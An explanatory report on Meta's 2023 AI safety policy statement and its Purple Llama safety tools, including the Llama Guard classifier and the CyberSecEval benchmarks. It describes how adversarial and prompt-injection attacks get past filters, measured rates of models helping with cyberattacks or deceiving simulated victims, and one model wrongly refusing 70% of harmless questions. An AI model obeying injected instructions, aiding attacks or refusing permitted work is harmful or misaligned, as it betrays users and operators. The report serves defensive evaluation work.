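# Meta's October 2023 statement on AI risk research, and what followed

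## What did the UK government ask about risk research, and what did Meta answer?

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops the Llama family of large language models. Unlike most of its rivals, it publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. In September 2023 the UK government asked Meta and several other AI companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas, including "prioritising research on risks posed by AI". Meta published its answer ("the 2023 response") on 27 October (Meta, 2023). The part on risk research ("the research section") is just under 600 words long. Britain had no AI safety law behind the request, so statements like this were among the few things outsiders could hold a company to.

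### The request and the promises behind it

The occasion was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK Government counted about 150 attendees from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The summit was about frontier AI, the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of their day. On the second day, a number of countries and companies agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists Meta among the companies present.

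Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their policies on the same Friday, according to the UK Government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection, a smaller American developer, joined late and is the seventh company on the government's web page of answers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023). The government asked companies how they manage risk as their models grow more capable, how they test the models, what they report and to whom, how they guard the weights against theft, how outsiders can report faults, how people can recognise AI-generated material, what research they do on risks, how they prevent misuse, and what goes into their training data.

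Six of the nine British areas, including research, correspond to voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had already announced at the White House on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) gives the full text of all eight commitments. In the seventh, the companies promise to prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy, and to advance AI safety research in general. In the first, which is mainly about red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults), they also promise to continue more technical research on interpretability, meaning how a system arrives at its decisions, and on making systems harder to misuse.

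A clause on scope weakens the commitments. Those that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Llama 2, Meta's newest model, was weaker than GPT-4, so they did not cover it. The promises about research mention no particular model, so that limit does not obviously apply to them.

In four of the nine areas of its 2023 response, Meta repeated almost the same paragraph about these commitments, calling them "an emerging industry-wide consensus" around things it had been building into its products for years. The research section has no such paragraph, although Meta had made a specific promise about research three months earlier.

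### Four practices for risk research

On the day the answers appeared, the government also published a guide for reading them, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), or Emerging Processes for short. It contains 42 practices under the same nine headings. The government called it a "potential menu" and mandated none of it. Companies had contributed to its drafting, but since it came out together with their answers, a company may not have had the final list at hand when it wrote. A gap between the list and an answer is therefore weaker evidence than a broken promise would be. Under research, the government listed four practices:

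- Do research to advance AI safety. Ten subjects follow: interpretability and explainability; evaluation; robustness against attack; reliability and controllability, often called alignment; bias and discrimination; privacy; hallucinations, meaning a model's tendency to state falsehoods; cybersecurity; criminality; and other harms to society, such as misinformation.
- Build tools that defend against harms from the company's own systems. These should be ready by the time a system comes out, and the government thought it might sometimes be right to delay a release until they are. It also warned that a freely available tool may lose some of its effect, because attackers can study it.
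- Work with outside researchers on the social effects of systems already in use, for example by joining data with internet platforms or by lending computing power. Companies should not refuse access to researchers because they expect criticism from them.
- Publish the results, unless publication might itself cause harm.

### What Meta put forward

Meta began by citing "substantial investments in improving AI research", in which it included interdisciplinary work on risk. It gave no amount or headcount and did not separate risk research from everything else, so nobody could later check whether the investment had grown or shrunk.

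The longest item, about two fifths of the section, is Open Loop, a programme in which Meta brings together policymakers and technology companies to try out rules before they take effect. The companies apply a draft policy written by the participants, which Meta calls a "prototype", or an existing law or voluntary framework, to their own products to see whether they can understand and follow it. The method was already well established. Meta's *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* describes a trial in which ten European businesses tested an AI risk assessment modelled on those required by EU data protection law, and another with two Singaporean authorities and 12 companies on how to explain AI decisions. The 2023 response added programmes in Mexico and India, and announced the first one in the United States.

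The American programme was to examine how companies use the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued in January 2023, and to share the findings with NIST. Meta started the programme in November with the consultancy Accenture, according to Meta's *Open Loop US program* (2024).

This is research of a sort, and regulators can use it, but it studies rules and how well companies cope with them. A trial of guidance on explainability may show that a small firm cannot tell what the guidance requires. It will not improve anyone's understanding of what happens inside a model, which is how the government defined explainability. Open Loop also does not study the effects of Meta's own systems on society. It fits the government's practice on outside collaboration only on a very generous reading.

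Meta's programme for academics, the Open Innovation AI Research Community, comes closer. University partners would study the privacy, safety and security of large language models, comment on Meta's models and "set an agenda for future collaborative research". That touches at least two of the ten subjects and gives outsiders a part in the work. But Meta left the agenda for the members to write later, and the section doesn't include the number of members, any grants or a promise of access to unreleased models or internal data. Meta also expected the community to become a group "championing large open-source foundation models". Members can still do critical work on open models, but that aim makes the community an awkward place to ask whether Meta should release them.

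The last item is a workshop at the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers there were writing a "standards profile", which adapts NIST's framework for developers of general-purpose models, and Meta wrote that they had used Llama 2 "to test and improve" it. The Berkeley team's own description makes Meta's part look small. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, explained that they had applied the draft to four models: GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2. For each step of the guidance they rated each model's developer high, medium or low, or "unclear" where they found too little information. They worked after the models' release and from public information alone. Three other companies' models thus served the project in the same way as Llama 2, and the test itself required nothing of Meta beyond what it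 had already published. Taking part in the workshop was a real contribution, as was Meta's feedback, but more than 70 people had given the project input by October, according to the slides of Barrett (2023), in *Future Proof?*

The section covers the government's ten subjects thinly. Privacy and security are among the academics' topics, and explainability is among Open Loop's. Alignment, hallucinations and crime do not appear. Meta did not name a technical question it intended to answer, a budget for the work or a date for results. It also did not name any defensive tools, although it launched Purple Llama, a project for such tools, less than six weeks later.

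Meta also described relevant work outside the section on research. Under model evaluations, it described the safety work on Llama 2: the categories of risk it had considered, the kinds of manipulation its testers had tried, and specific tests of whether the model could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It called the findings from the weapons tests "marginal" and said it had mitigated them. It had published much of this detail in a research paper. Under identifiers, it described a visible watermark on pictures from its image generator, and the government gives watermarking as an example of a defensive tool. Including this work makes Meta's research look better than the research section alone does. But these passages describe finished work on existing products and set out no research programme for the risks of future ones.

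### FAIR and the case for open release

Meta's answer on research also left out FAIR, its Fundamental AI Research laboratory, which is a stranger omission because FAIR was the company's best-known research body. Meta mentioned it under responsible capability scaling instead, writing that FAIR had spent the past decade "working to develop safer AI systems". It added that it continued to invest in its Responsible AI Team, which worked on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency, but it named no project of either group. For responsible capability scaling, the government was looking for companies to fix levels of risk in advance and prepare to pause development if a model reached them without the right safeguards. Meta described its record and values but did not set any such levels.

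Meta's argument about openness is similarly out of place. It comes at the end of the answer on reporting vulnerabilities, after a list of web addresses for bug reports. Meta answered the separate question of how it monitors misuse with only "See response above", so the argument is also part of that answer.

Meta argued that releasing models openly tends to make AI systems safer, because thousands of outside contributors can examine and work on them. It said this community finds potential risks sooner than a company's staff would alone and can work to mitigate them, and that academics, civil society groups and others can also check whether a model behaves as society expects. As evidence, Meta pointed to the more than a thousand models and software frameworks it had released over a decade, which it said had helped it and other developers build safer systems. But it also said that "not every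 model or technology is appropriate for open source licences".

In Emerging Processes, the government agreed that open access to low-risk models may improve understanding of their safety, because more people can scrutinise and test them. But it objected that a company has "less oversight of downstream uses" once it gives away the weights. A company that serves a model through its own computers can see how customers use it, block a user, add a filter or return to an earlier version. Giving away the weights removes many of these options, though the company can still try to enforce its licence. Barrett similarly pointed out that nobody can withdraw every copy once the weights are available for download. He also argued that openness can make a system safer for the people who use it while making it easier for someone to turn the system against the public, two groups that Meta's argument doesn't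 distinguish.

Meta did not address how repairs would reach the copies of a model already in use. Finding a fault reduces harm only if they do, and a person who wants the faulty version can keep it. Meta gave no example of a danger that outsiders had found in one of its models and it had then removed. Its long record of releases is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a programming framework offers much less scope for misuse than a general-purpose language model.

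The two sides agreed in principle more than their tone suggests, since both thought that some models are suitable for open release and others are not. The government used risk as a rough criterion, while Meta gave no test for deciding which models are unsuitable. Five months later, in comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, Meta (2024) acknowledged a "risk/reward tradeoff" in any approach to release and said it was not "dogmatic".

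### How outsiders read the response

Within days, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. For the review, 15 people with backgrounds in AI safety, regulation, security and forecasting compared six companies' answers with the 42 practices. An answer earned two points if it met a practice, one if it perhaps did and none if it did not, and at least two people checked every score. Anthropic scored highest, with 82% of the possible 84 points, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. Meta's was the only failing grade on the reviewers' scale.

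Meta lost most of its points on securing model weights and preventing misuse, where a company that gives its weights away has little to offer. Its total score therefore partly reflects its choice to release its models openly, which the reviewers said was the subject of an "emotive debate". Meta received good marks on research even though its research section contains little. This is probably because any published safety research, whatever its size or subject, satisfies the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". All six companies met that practice, and the reviewers took this as a sign that the government might have worded it too broadly.

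The American commitments have the same weakness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. Meta scored 67% overall and 75% on the commitment to research societal risks. Under that commitment, it got credit for safety research, as did 11 other companies, and for privacy and protecting children. It got none for empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection did. Wang and colleagues called the commitment to research societal risks the clearest case of vague wording and doubted whether such general promises mean anything. They gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the same goal.

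The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival, was harsher. In its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares and Matthew Gray each ranked the same six companies and put Meta last by a wide margin. They had seen the Leverhulme ranking, so their rankings were not fully independent of it, and Soares said he had only skimmed the policies. He would have given all six companies a failing grade. He also thought that publishing model weights already did more harm than good, so Meta had little chance of ranking high with him.

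On research, Soares criticised the government. He found its wording about identifying and addressing "emerging risks" "somewhat off-key". It suggested that companies would watch their language models for bad behaviour and correct it as they went along, whereas he expected the whole current approach to building AI to prove unsafe at higher levels of capability. He would have asked for technical alignment research, because that wording allows for the finding that developers must abandon a line of work. Whether or not he is right about current methods, a question about alignment would have been hard to answer with a programme for testing regulations. Gray thought OpenAI had given "the real deal" even in response to the government's wording, because it named a specific problem: present training methods depend on human supervision, and people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much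 cleverer than themselves. Meta's research section does not name a problem of that kind.

Gray wrote that Meta "believes in open source" and was "fighting the brief at several points". He did not list the points, but Meta's answer on capability scaling fits the description, as does its cross-reference in place of an answer on misuse. He was also sceptical of the whole exercise. He wrote that a written policy gives a reader little to evaluate unless the company resists the questions or says something plainly foolish, and that a meaningful judgement would probably have to rest on the companies' track records and their other statements.

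## What is Purple Llama, and how well does its safety classifier work?

On 7 December 2023, Meta launched Purple Llama, a project for openly released safety tools and tests, which supplied the defensive tools missing from its earlier answer. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) introduced two components. Llama Guard is a safety classifier, a model that labels another model's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. CyberSecEval tests whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it and a purple team does both.

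The licences allow research and commercial use. Meta named about 20 partners but gave few of them a specific task. The partners included Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon's cloud business, IBM, Nvidia and MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Meta presented the security tests as a way to address some of the risks in the White House commitments. For Llama Guard, it instead pointed to its own guide for developers, which recommends filtering everything that enters or leaves a language model.

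### Timing, and the case for publishing a filter

The UK Government had advised companies to have defensive tools ready at or before a model's release. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and advised developers to use filters, but didn't provide one of its own for another five months. It released later filters alongside their models, with Llama Guard 2 accompanying Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama Guard 3 accompanying Llama 3.1 that July. Llama 4 came out on 5 April 2025, but Llama Guard 4 didn't follow until 29 April, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. Developers could use the older versions in the meantime.

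Attackers can study a published filter, and the government had also warned that someone could use parts of one to train a more harmful model. In *Llama Guard*, the paper that describes the classifier, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued for publishing it so that researchers and developers could use it without depending on paid services and adapt it to their own needs. At the launch, Meta added that AI developers cannot solve safety problems in isolation and that shared tools would help to standardise practice. Inan and colleagues considered the risk that someone would use Llama Guard, which is a language model, as a chatbot. They hired outside testers, who found no risks beyond those of Llama 2. The paper does not discuss whether publication makes the filter easier to evade.

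Llama Guard is a downloadable filter, which suits a company that gives its models away, but whoever runs the model decides whether to install it. The filter can protect a product's users if the developer wants the product to be safe, but it can't stop someone who downloads Llama to misuse it and leaves the filter off.

### How Llama Guard works

Inan and colleagues built the classifier on Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama 2 model, with about 7 billion weights, because it is cheap to run. They took opening messages from a collection that Anthropic had published and had an internal Llama model write answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then marked each message and answer as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters for training and the rest for testing. Coverage is uneven, with 3,915 of the messages involving criminal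 planning but only 89 involving suicide or self-harm.

To use Llama Guard, a developer sends it a prompt with four parts:

- A numbered list of categories, with a description of what each one allows and forbids. Meta's original list has six: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.
- An instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's answers.
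- The conversation itself.
- The required format: "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

Users mostly ask for information and models mostly provide it, so a question and its answer can get different verdicts. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. The answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning, even though the question is safe.

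The verdict also comes with a score. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in Llama 2, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" serves as a score between 0 and 1. The developer sets a threshold and blocks messages that score above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones.

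A developer with other rules can write a different list of categories into the prompt, and may add two to four examples for each. To allow this, Inan and colleagues varied the list during training. They sometimes removed categories that an example did not violate. In other cases they removed the violated categories and changed the label to "safe", so the model would learn to judge only by the list in the prompt. If prompting is not enough, the developer can train the model further on new data.

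### How to read the scores

Recall is the share of harmful messages that a filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with 80% recall catches 80 of them. If its false positive rate is 4%, it also flags 396 of the 9,900 harmless messages. Only 80 of the 476 flagged messages are harmful, so precision is about 17%.

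Most comparisons report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The filter in the example has an F1 of 28 out of 100. If half of the 10,000 messages were harmful, the same filter, with the same recall and false positive rate, would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 87. F1 scores from different test sets are therefore hard to compare. About 7% of the messages in ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a public chatbot, are toxic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Many other sets contain only harmful messages.

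### Meta's own results

Inan and colleagues used a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. It summarises precision and recall across all thresholds in one number, where 1 is the best possible result. They compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API, an older tool for detecting abusive comments.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service | Perspective API |
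|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, user messages | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, model answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The large lead on Meta's own test set is little evidence of how good the rivals are, because the test examples came from the same collection as the training data and the same team had labelled both under the same rules. OpenAI's service, for instance, had no category for illegal weapons and scored 0.035 on that part of the test. The result does show that a small model can learn a company's definitions well from a modest amount of data.

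The other two test sets are fairer. On OpenAI's set, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding a few examples raised the score to 0.872, ahead of OpenAI's own service. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard came first, but all three tools did badly.

### From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4

Each new version is built on a newer Llama model, starting with Llama 3 8B for Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard 3 is built on Llama 3.1 8B, handles eight languages and follows MLCommons' standard list of hazards, according to Microsoft's model description, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. Meta later added a version with 1 billion weights, small enough for use on devices, and one with 11 billion that also checks images. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights, handles text and images in one model and covers 14 categories.

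Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as the latest version, and researchers were still testing that version in November 2026. Meta has become less open about how it trains the classifier. A table of safety classifiers in *TRACE* (2026) gives 13,997 training examples for the first Llama Guard and no figure for any later version.

### What outside tests found

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, June 2024) presented a competing classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. On five public sets of user messages, the first Llama Guard had an average F1 of 74.4, Llama Guard 2 had 77.0, OpenAI's GPT-4 with suitable instructions had 84.6, and WildGuard had 86.1. On OpenAI's moderation set, however, both Llama Guards beat WildGuard and GPT-4.

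The difference was much larger for adversarial messages, which are worded to get around a model's safety training. On the WildGuard team's own test set, Llama Guard 2 scored 85.6 on plain messages and 46.1 on adversarial ones, while WildGuard scored 91.7 and 85.5. The team also sent 2,000 harmful adversarial requests to a chatbot, which complied with 79.8% of them without a filter, 53.1% with Llama Guard 2 as the filter and 2.4% with WildGuard.

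WildGuard had an advantage here because its training data included adversarial messages made by the same method. When Rao and colleagues left the adversarial data out, WildGuard's adversarial score fell from 85.5 to 77.1. This suggests that training on such messages, as the UK government had advised companies to do, could help other filters too. Even so, determined users can get past filters of this kind.

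Bassani and Sanchez (2024), who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and have no classifier of their own to promote, tested 13 models on 40 datasets in *GuardBench*. Llama Guard 2 had the best score on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, and on a test of hate speech. It also caught 87% of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 13% for the first version. It did worse on conversations, scoring 39 on one large set, compared with 76 for the best model.

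Bassani and Sanchez also machine-translated about 31,000 user messages into four languages. The table gives F1 scores for four of the models, including MD-Judge, a classifier from another research team.

| Model | English | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 81.6 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 70.8 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 82.8 | 72.8 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama Guard, retrained by outsiders on stricter rules | 85.0 | 81.9 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
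| MD-Judge | 86.1 | 68.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.1 |

The retrained model is good evidence for Meta's argument about openness. Other researchers took the published weights of the first Llama Guard, trained them further and got better results in all five languages than Meta's next version. They could not have done that with a filter available only as a paid service. However, the stricter rules made the retrained model score lower on XSTest than both of Meta's versions.

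The more recent *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 classifiers on 79,331 English messages. Llama Guard 4 caught 33% of the messages labelled unsafe and came twelfth, while the best model, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, caught 84%. The paper reports a precision of 79% for Llama Guard 4, but its chart of right and wrong verdicts implies about 60%, so its figures on false alarms may be unreliable.

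*Exstill* (November 2026) covers 72,229 items in six languages. Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 F1 points below the paper's own 4-billion-weight classifier in English, and further below it in other languages. But it had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 6.8%, compared with 9.8% for the paper's classifier and 17.8% to 29.2% for the other public classifiers. Among the 9,900 harmless messages in the earlier example, Llama Guard 4 would raise about 670 false alarms, and the classifier with the highest rate would raise about 2,900. The operator of a general chatbot with few harmful users might reasonably prefer Llama Guard 4, whereas the operator of a service for children would probably want higher recall.

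### How much is a matter of definition?

Some of these gaps exist because the testers and Meta define harm differently. About 85% of the messages used by Harsh and colleagues come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset whose labels they derived from automatic toxicity scores. Bassani and Sanchez had excluded that dataset for this reason. The labels count profanity as unsafe, but profanity is not on the MLCommons list. Llama Guard 4 caught 12% of the profanity, 81% of the violent content, and 82% of the content on suicide and self-harm. Harsh and colleagues suspected that it relies on keywords, but the different definitions of harm explain much of the pattern just as well. They explain less well the 33% recall on hate speech, which Meta's categories do cover.

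The same problem affects a multilingual test of toxic messages in *OpenGuardrails* (2025). Llama Guard 3 averaged 46.6 and Llama Guard 4 averaged 41.7, while PolyGuard, a classifier built for many languages, averaged 80.9. Llama Guard 4 scored even lower in English, at 37.6, so weakness in other languages cannot be the main cause of its low average.

The wording of the rules matters too. Bassani and Sanchez tested Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model with no special training for this task, using MD-Judge's written policy instead of its own. Its F1 on English messages rose from 80.4 to 85.6, a bigger gain than Meta made between the first two versions of Llama Guard. Comparisons do not always give Llama Guard a policy written for the test. Artificial Analysis ran Llama Guard 3 and 4 with their standard categories but wrote a policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which expects one.

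People also disagree about what is harmful. Rao and colleagues had three people label each message in their test, and the labelers agreed only moderately on harmfulness. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *BabelSafe* that general lists of harms are flawed because they miss local law. They built a test from the regulations of 13 jurisdictions, and human annotators agreed with its labels 81.6% of the time.

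Differing definitions of harm cannot explain all of these results. Rao and colleagues applied the same definition to plain and adversarial messages, and Llama Guard 2 still scored almost 40 points lower on the adversarial ones. Bassani and Sanchez used the same messages in every language, and it scored 7 to 10 points lower outside English. These are real weaknesses of the early versions, and *Exstill* suggests that the language weakness persists in Llama Guard 4.

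### Prompt injection

Llama Guard was not meant to stop prompt injection, one of the most serious security problems of language models. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. An instruction to forward a private document may contain nothing violent, sexual or hateful, so a filter for harmful subjects may well let it through.

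The day after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) complained in *Announcing Purple Llama*, a blog post with the same title as Meta's, that the launch material mentioned prompt injection only once. That mention, in the guide for developers, wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. Willison considered prompt injection far more important than either subject that CyberSecEval covered, and guessed that Meta had said so little about it because nobody, including Meta, knew how to fix it. Inan and colleagues did warn, in the 13 December version of their paper, that prompt injection might work on Llama Guard itself.

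Meta released its first detector, Prompt Guard, in July 2024. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes its successor, which looks for both prompt injections and attempts to get around safety training. It comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million weights, and even the larger is less than a hundredth the size of Llama Guard 4. *SoK* (2025), an independent comparison of such tools, gave Prompt Guard the best overall score. However, that score averages five measures, including speed and memory use, on which small models do well. Prompt Guard's results at detecting attacks were weaker and suggested possible gaps.

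In 2025 Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta published LlamaFirewall, an open-source system for protecting AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. Prompt injection does the most damage in agents because a planted instruction can lead to an action as well as a bad answer. Later work on securing agents, including *AgentWall* (2026), cites LlamaFirewall.

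## What does CyberSecEval measure, and do outside researchers trust it?

CyberSecEval, the other half of the Purple Llama launch, is a set of security tests that any developer can run on a language model. Meta has published four versions. The first, from December 2023, measures how often a model writes insecure code in ordinary programming work and how often it complies with requests to help with a cyberattack. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and applies it to seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama (Meta's models for programming) and OpenAI GPT families.

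### Insecure code

Programmers at Meta accepted 22% of the suggestions from an in-house coding tool, so insecure code suggested by a model can end up in working software.

To find such habits, Meta wrote the Insecure Code Detector, a set of 189 rules that search program text for risky patterns. The rules cover 50 weaknesses from a standard industry list, in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust. One well-known risk is the C function strcpy, which copies text without checking that it fits into the space reserved for it. The test has three steps:

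1. Meta runs the detector over a large collection of open-source code and picks out the flawed lines.
2. It turns each find into a task. In an autocomplete test, the model gets the ten lines before the flaw and has to continue. In an instruction test, another language model has turned the flawed passage into a written request for similar code.
3. The detector checks what the model writes. The model passes if no rule matches.

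The score is the share of tests passed:

pass rate = (autocomplete passes + instruction passes) / (autocomplete tests + instruction tests)

On average, the models wrote flagged code in 30% of the tests. Bhatt and colleagues reported that models that were better at coding wrote flagged code more often. They suspected models that learn more from their training data also pick up more of its bad coding practices.

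The evidence that more capable coding models write insecure code more often is weaker than it looks. Code Llama 34B Instruct, which Meta's researchers called the most capable coding model they had tested, failed 25% of the security tests, fewer than average. The researchers also measured coding ability by how closely a model's output resembled the original code, which contained the flaw. A model that reproduces the flawed line scores higher on coding ability and fails the security test, so part of the correlation may come from how Meta constructed the two scores.

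The detector also makes mistakes. The team labelled 50 outputs per language by hand and found that the detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. It rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed about a fifth of the insecure code. A rough correction is possible:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

If a model writes 1,000 pieces of code and the detector flags 300, about 96% of those, or 288, are actually insecure. If these 288 are 79% of all the insecure pieces, there are about 365 in total, and the true rate is about 36%. This estimate holds only if the detector is as accurate on that model as it was on Meta's sample. A model whose flaws the rules don't recognise will look safer than it is. Meta's sample is also small, with 50 outputs per language. If a third of them are insecure, one more missed flaw lowers recall for that language by about six percentage points.

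### Help with attacks

For the other test, security engineers wrote sentence fragments and combined them into requests for help with attacks, and a Llama chat model made the requests more varied. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The categories include scouting a network, hiding from its defenders and stealing data.

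The tested model answers each prompt three times. A program first checks each answer for the wording of a refusal. If it finds none, one Llama model describes what the answer would mean for an attack, and Code Llama 13B judges whether the answer would help. Bhatt and colleagues inspected 465 answers by hand and found that this procedure identified helpful ones with a precision of 94% and a recall of 84%.

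The models complied with 53% of the requests on average, according to the paper's summary, or 52% according to its main text. They were more helpful with requests that could have an innocent purpose, such as finding the machines on a network. The Code Llama models complied more often than the Llama 2 models. The team thought this was because the Code Llama models were more capable and possibly because they had received less safety training.

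Meta acknowledged that all the prompts were in English, that the testers asked only one question at a time, and that nobody checked whether the answers together would make a working attack. The results are therefore better evidence of how readily a model helps than of how much damage its help could do.

### What the later versions added

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) left the insecure-code tests unchanged and added tests of prompt injection, misuse of code interpreters, wrongful refusals and the ability to exploit software flaws.

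The prompt injection tests came four months after Willison complained that Meta neglected the subject. In each test, a developer's instructions set a rule, such as keeping a password secret, and a later input tries to make the model break it. That input may come from the user or from material that the model reads. All tested models failed too often for a developer to rely on them to obey instructions under attack, but Meta has given several figures for the failure rate. Its web page for *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) gives attack success rates of 25% to 50%, the paper's abstract gives 26% to 41% and its conclusion gives 13% to 47%. The last range is probably a mistake, because the paper earlier reports it as the result for code interpreters.

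On average, the models complied with 35% of 500 requests to misuse a code interpreter, which lets a model run the programs it writes. A judge model read the resulting code, but the team never ran it.

The wrongful refusal test measures how often models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. With newer models, average compliance with the attack requests had dropped from 52% to 28%, which Meta saw as a sign that the industry was taking the problem seriously. But Code Llama 70B, which now refused attack requests at close to the rate of the leading models, also refused 70% of the harmless questions, while several other models refused fewer than 15%. Without the wrongful refusal test, Code Llama 70B would have seemed much improved.

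Version 3 appeared in July 2024, and Meta used it to assess Llama 3. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, covered eight risks, with new tests of deception and hacking:

- Models tried to trick simulated victims, played by another language model, into opening malicious files or giving away secrets. On a scale of 1 to 5 for persuasion, human graders gave GPT-4 Turbo 2.90 and the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, 2.62.
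- Novices and experts attempted hacking challenges with that Llama model as an assistant. It did not significantly raise their success rate compared with search engines, although the study could have detected only large effects.
- The same model tried to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on a Windows machine by itself. It failed to exploit the machine effectively or to keep its access.

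In the older tests, the models wrote insecure code in 31% of the autocomplete tasks, and 22% of prompt injections succeeded against the largest Llama 3 model. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3's risks were comparable to those of other leading models. That standard is relative, so it would permit a release even if every leading model were dangerous.

Version 4, from 2025, turned to defence. AutoPatchBench tests whether models can repair flawed software. *SeCodePLT* (2024), which presents a rival benchmark, lists AutoPatchBench as having 136 tasks in C and C++ covering six kinds of weakness, with scoring that involves running the code. CyberSOCEval, which Meta made with the security company CrowdStrike, tests whether models can analyse malware and draw conclusions from reports about attackers.

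### Does the code have to work?

A model passes the insecure-code test if no rule matches its output, so a useless answer can pass. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), at Columbia University, raised this as one of their main objections to CyberSecEval when they introduced CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether code is both functional and secure. They also found CyberSecEval's tasks too vague. If a request doesn't specify what the program must do, it is hard to tell whether a secure answer is also correct.

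Other researchers have raised related objections. *Rethinking CyberSecEval* (Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, 2024) called Meta's work useful but said its main drawbacks lie in how it detects insecure code. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) found that most studies in the field test security and function separately, on different datasets, so the problem is not unique to Meta.

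Meta had anticipated part of this problem in 2023, when Bhatt and colleagues warned that a model that writes unusable code may still score well on security. As a check, they reported how closely the generated code resembled the original. That is a poor substitute for running the code, because correct code can look quite different from the original and a single wrong character can break a close copy. Wan and colleagues later acknowledged that the tests catch obviously bad practice but miss subtle bugs that depend on a program's logic. AutoPatchBench does run the code, but it tests repairs and does not change the original test.

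### Who checks the judge?

Young and Moody (2026), in *REFUSAL EVALUATION IN CODING LLMs AND CODE AGENTS*, reviewed 13 collections of prompts that ask models for malicious code, including the first three versions of CyberSecEval. None of those three versions came with a statistic on agreement between human raters. None of the 13 collections came with Fleiss' kappa, the statistic the reviewers recommend, which measures how far several raters agree beyond chance.

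Meta itself called the definition of helping an attack "subjective and complex". It checked 465 answers by hand and found that the automatic judge usually agreed with Meta's labels, but this does not show whether other security experts would have assigned the same labels. If they would not, the judge's 94% precision measures only agreement with one team's opinion.

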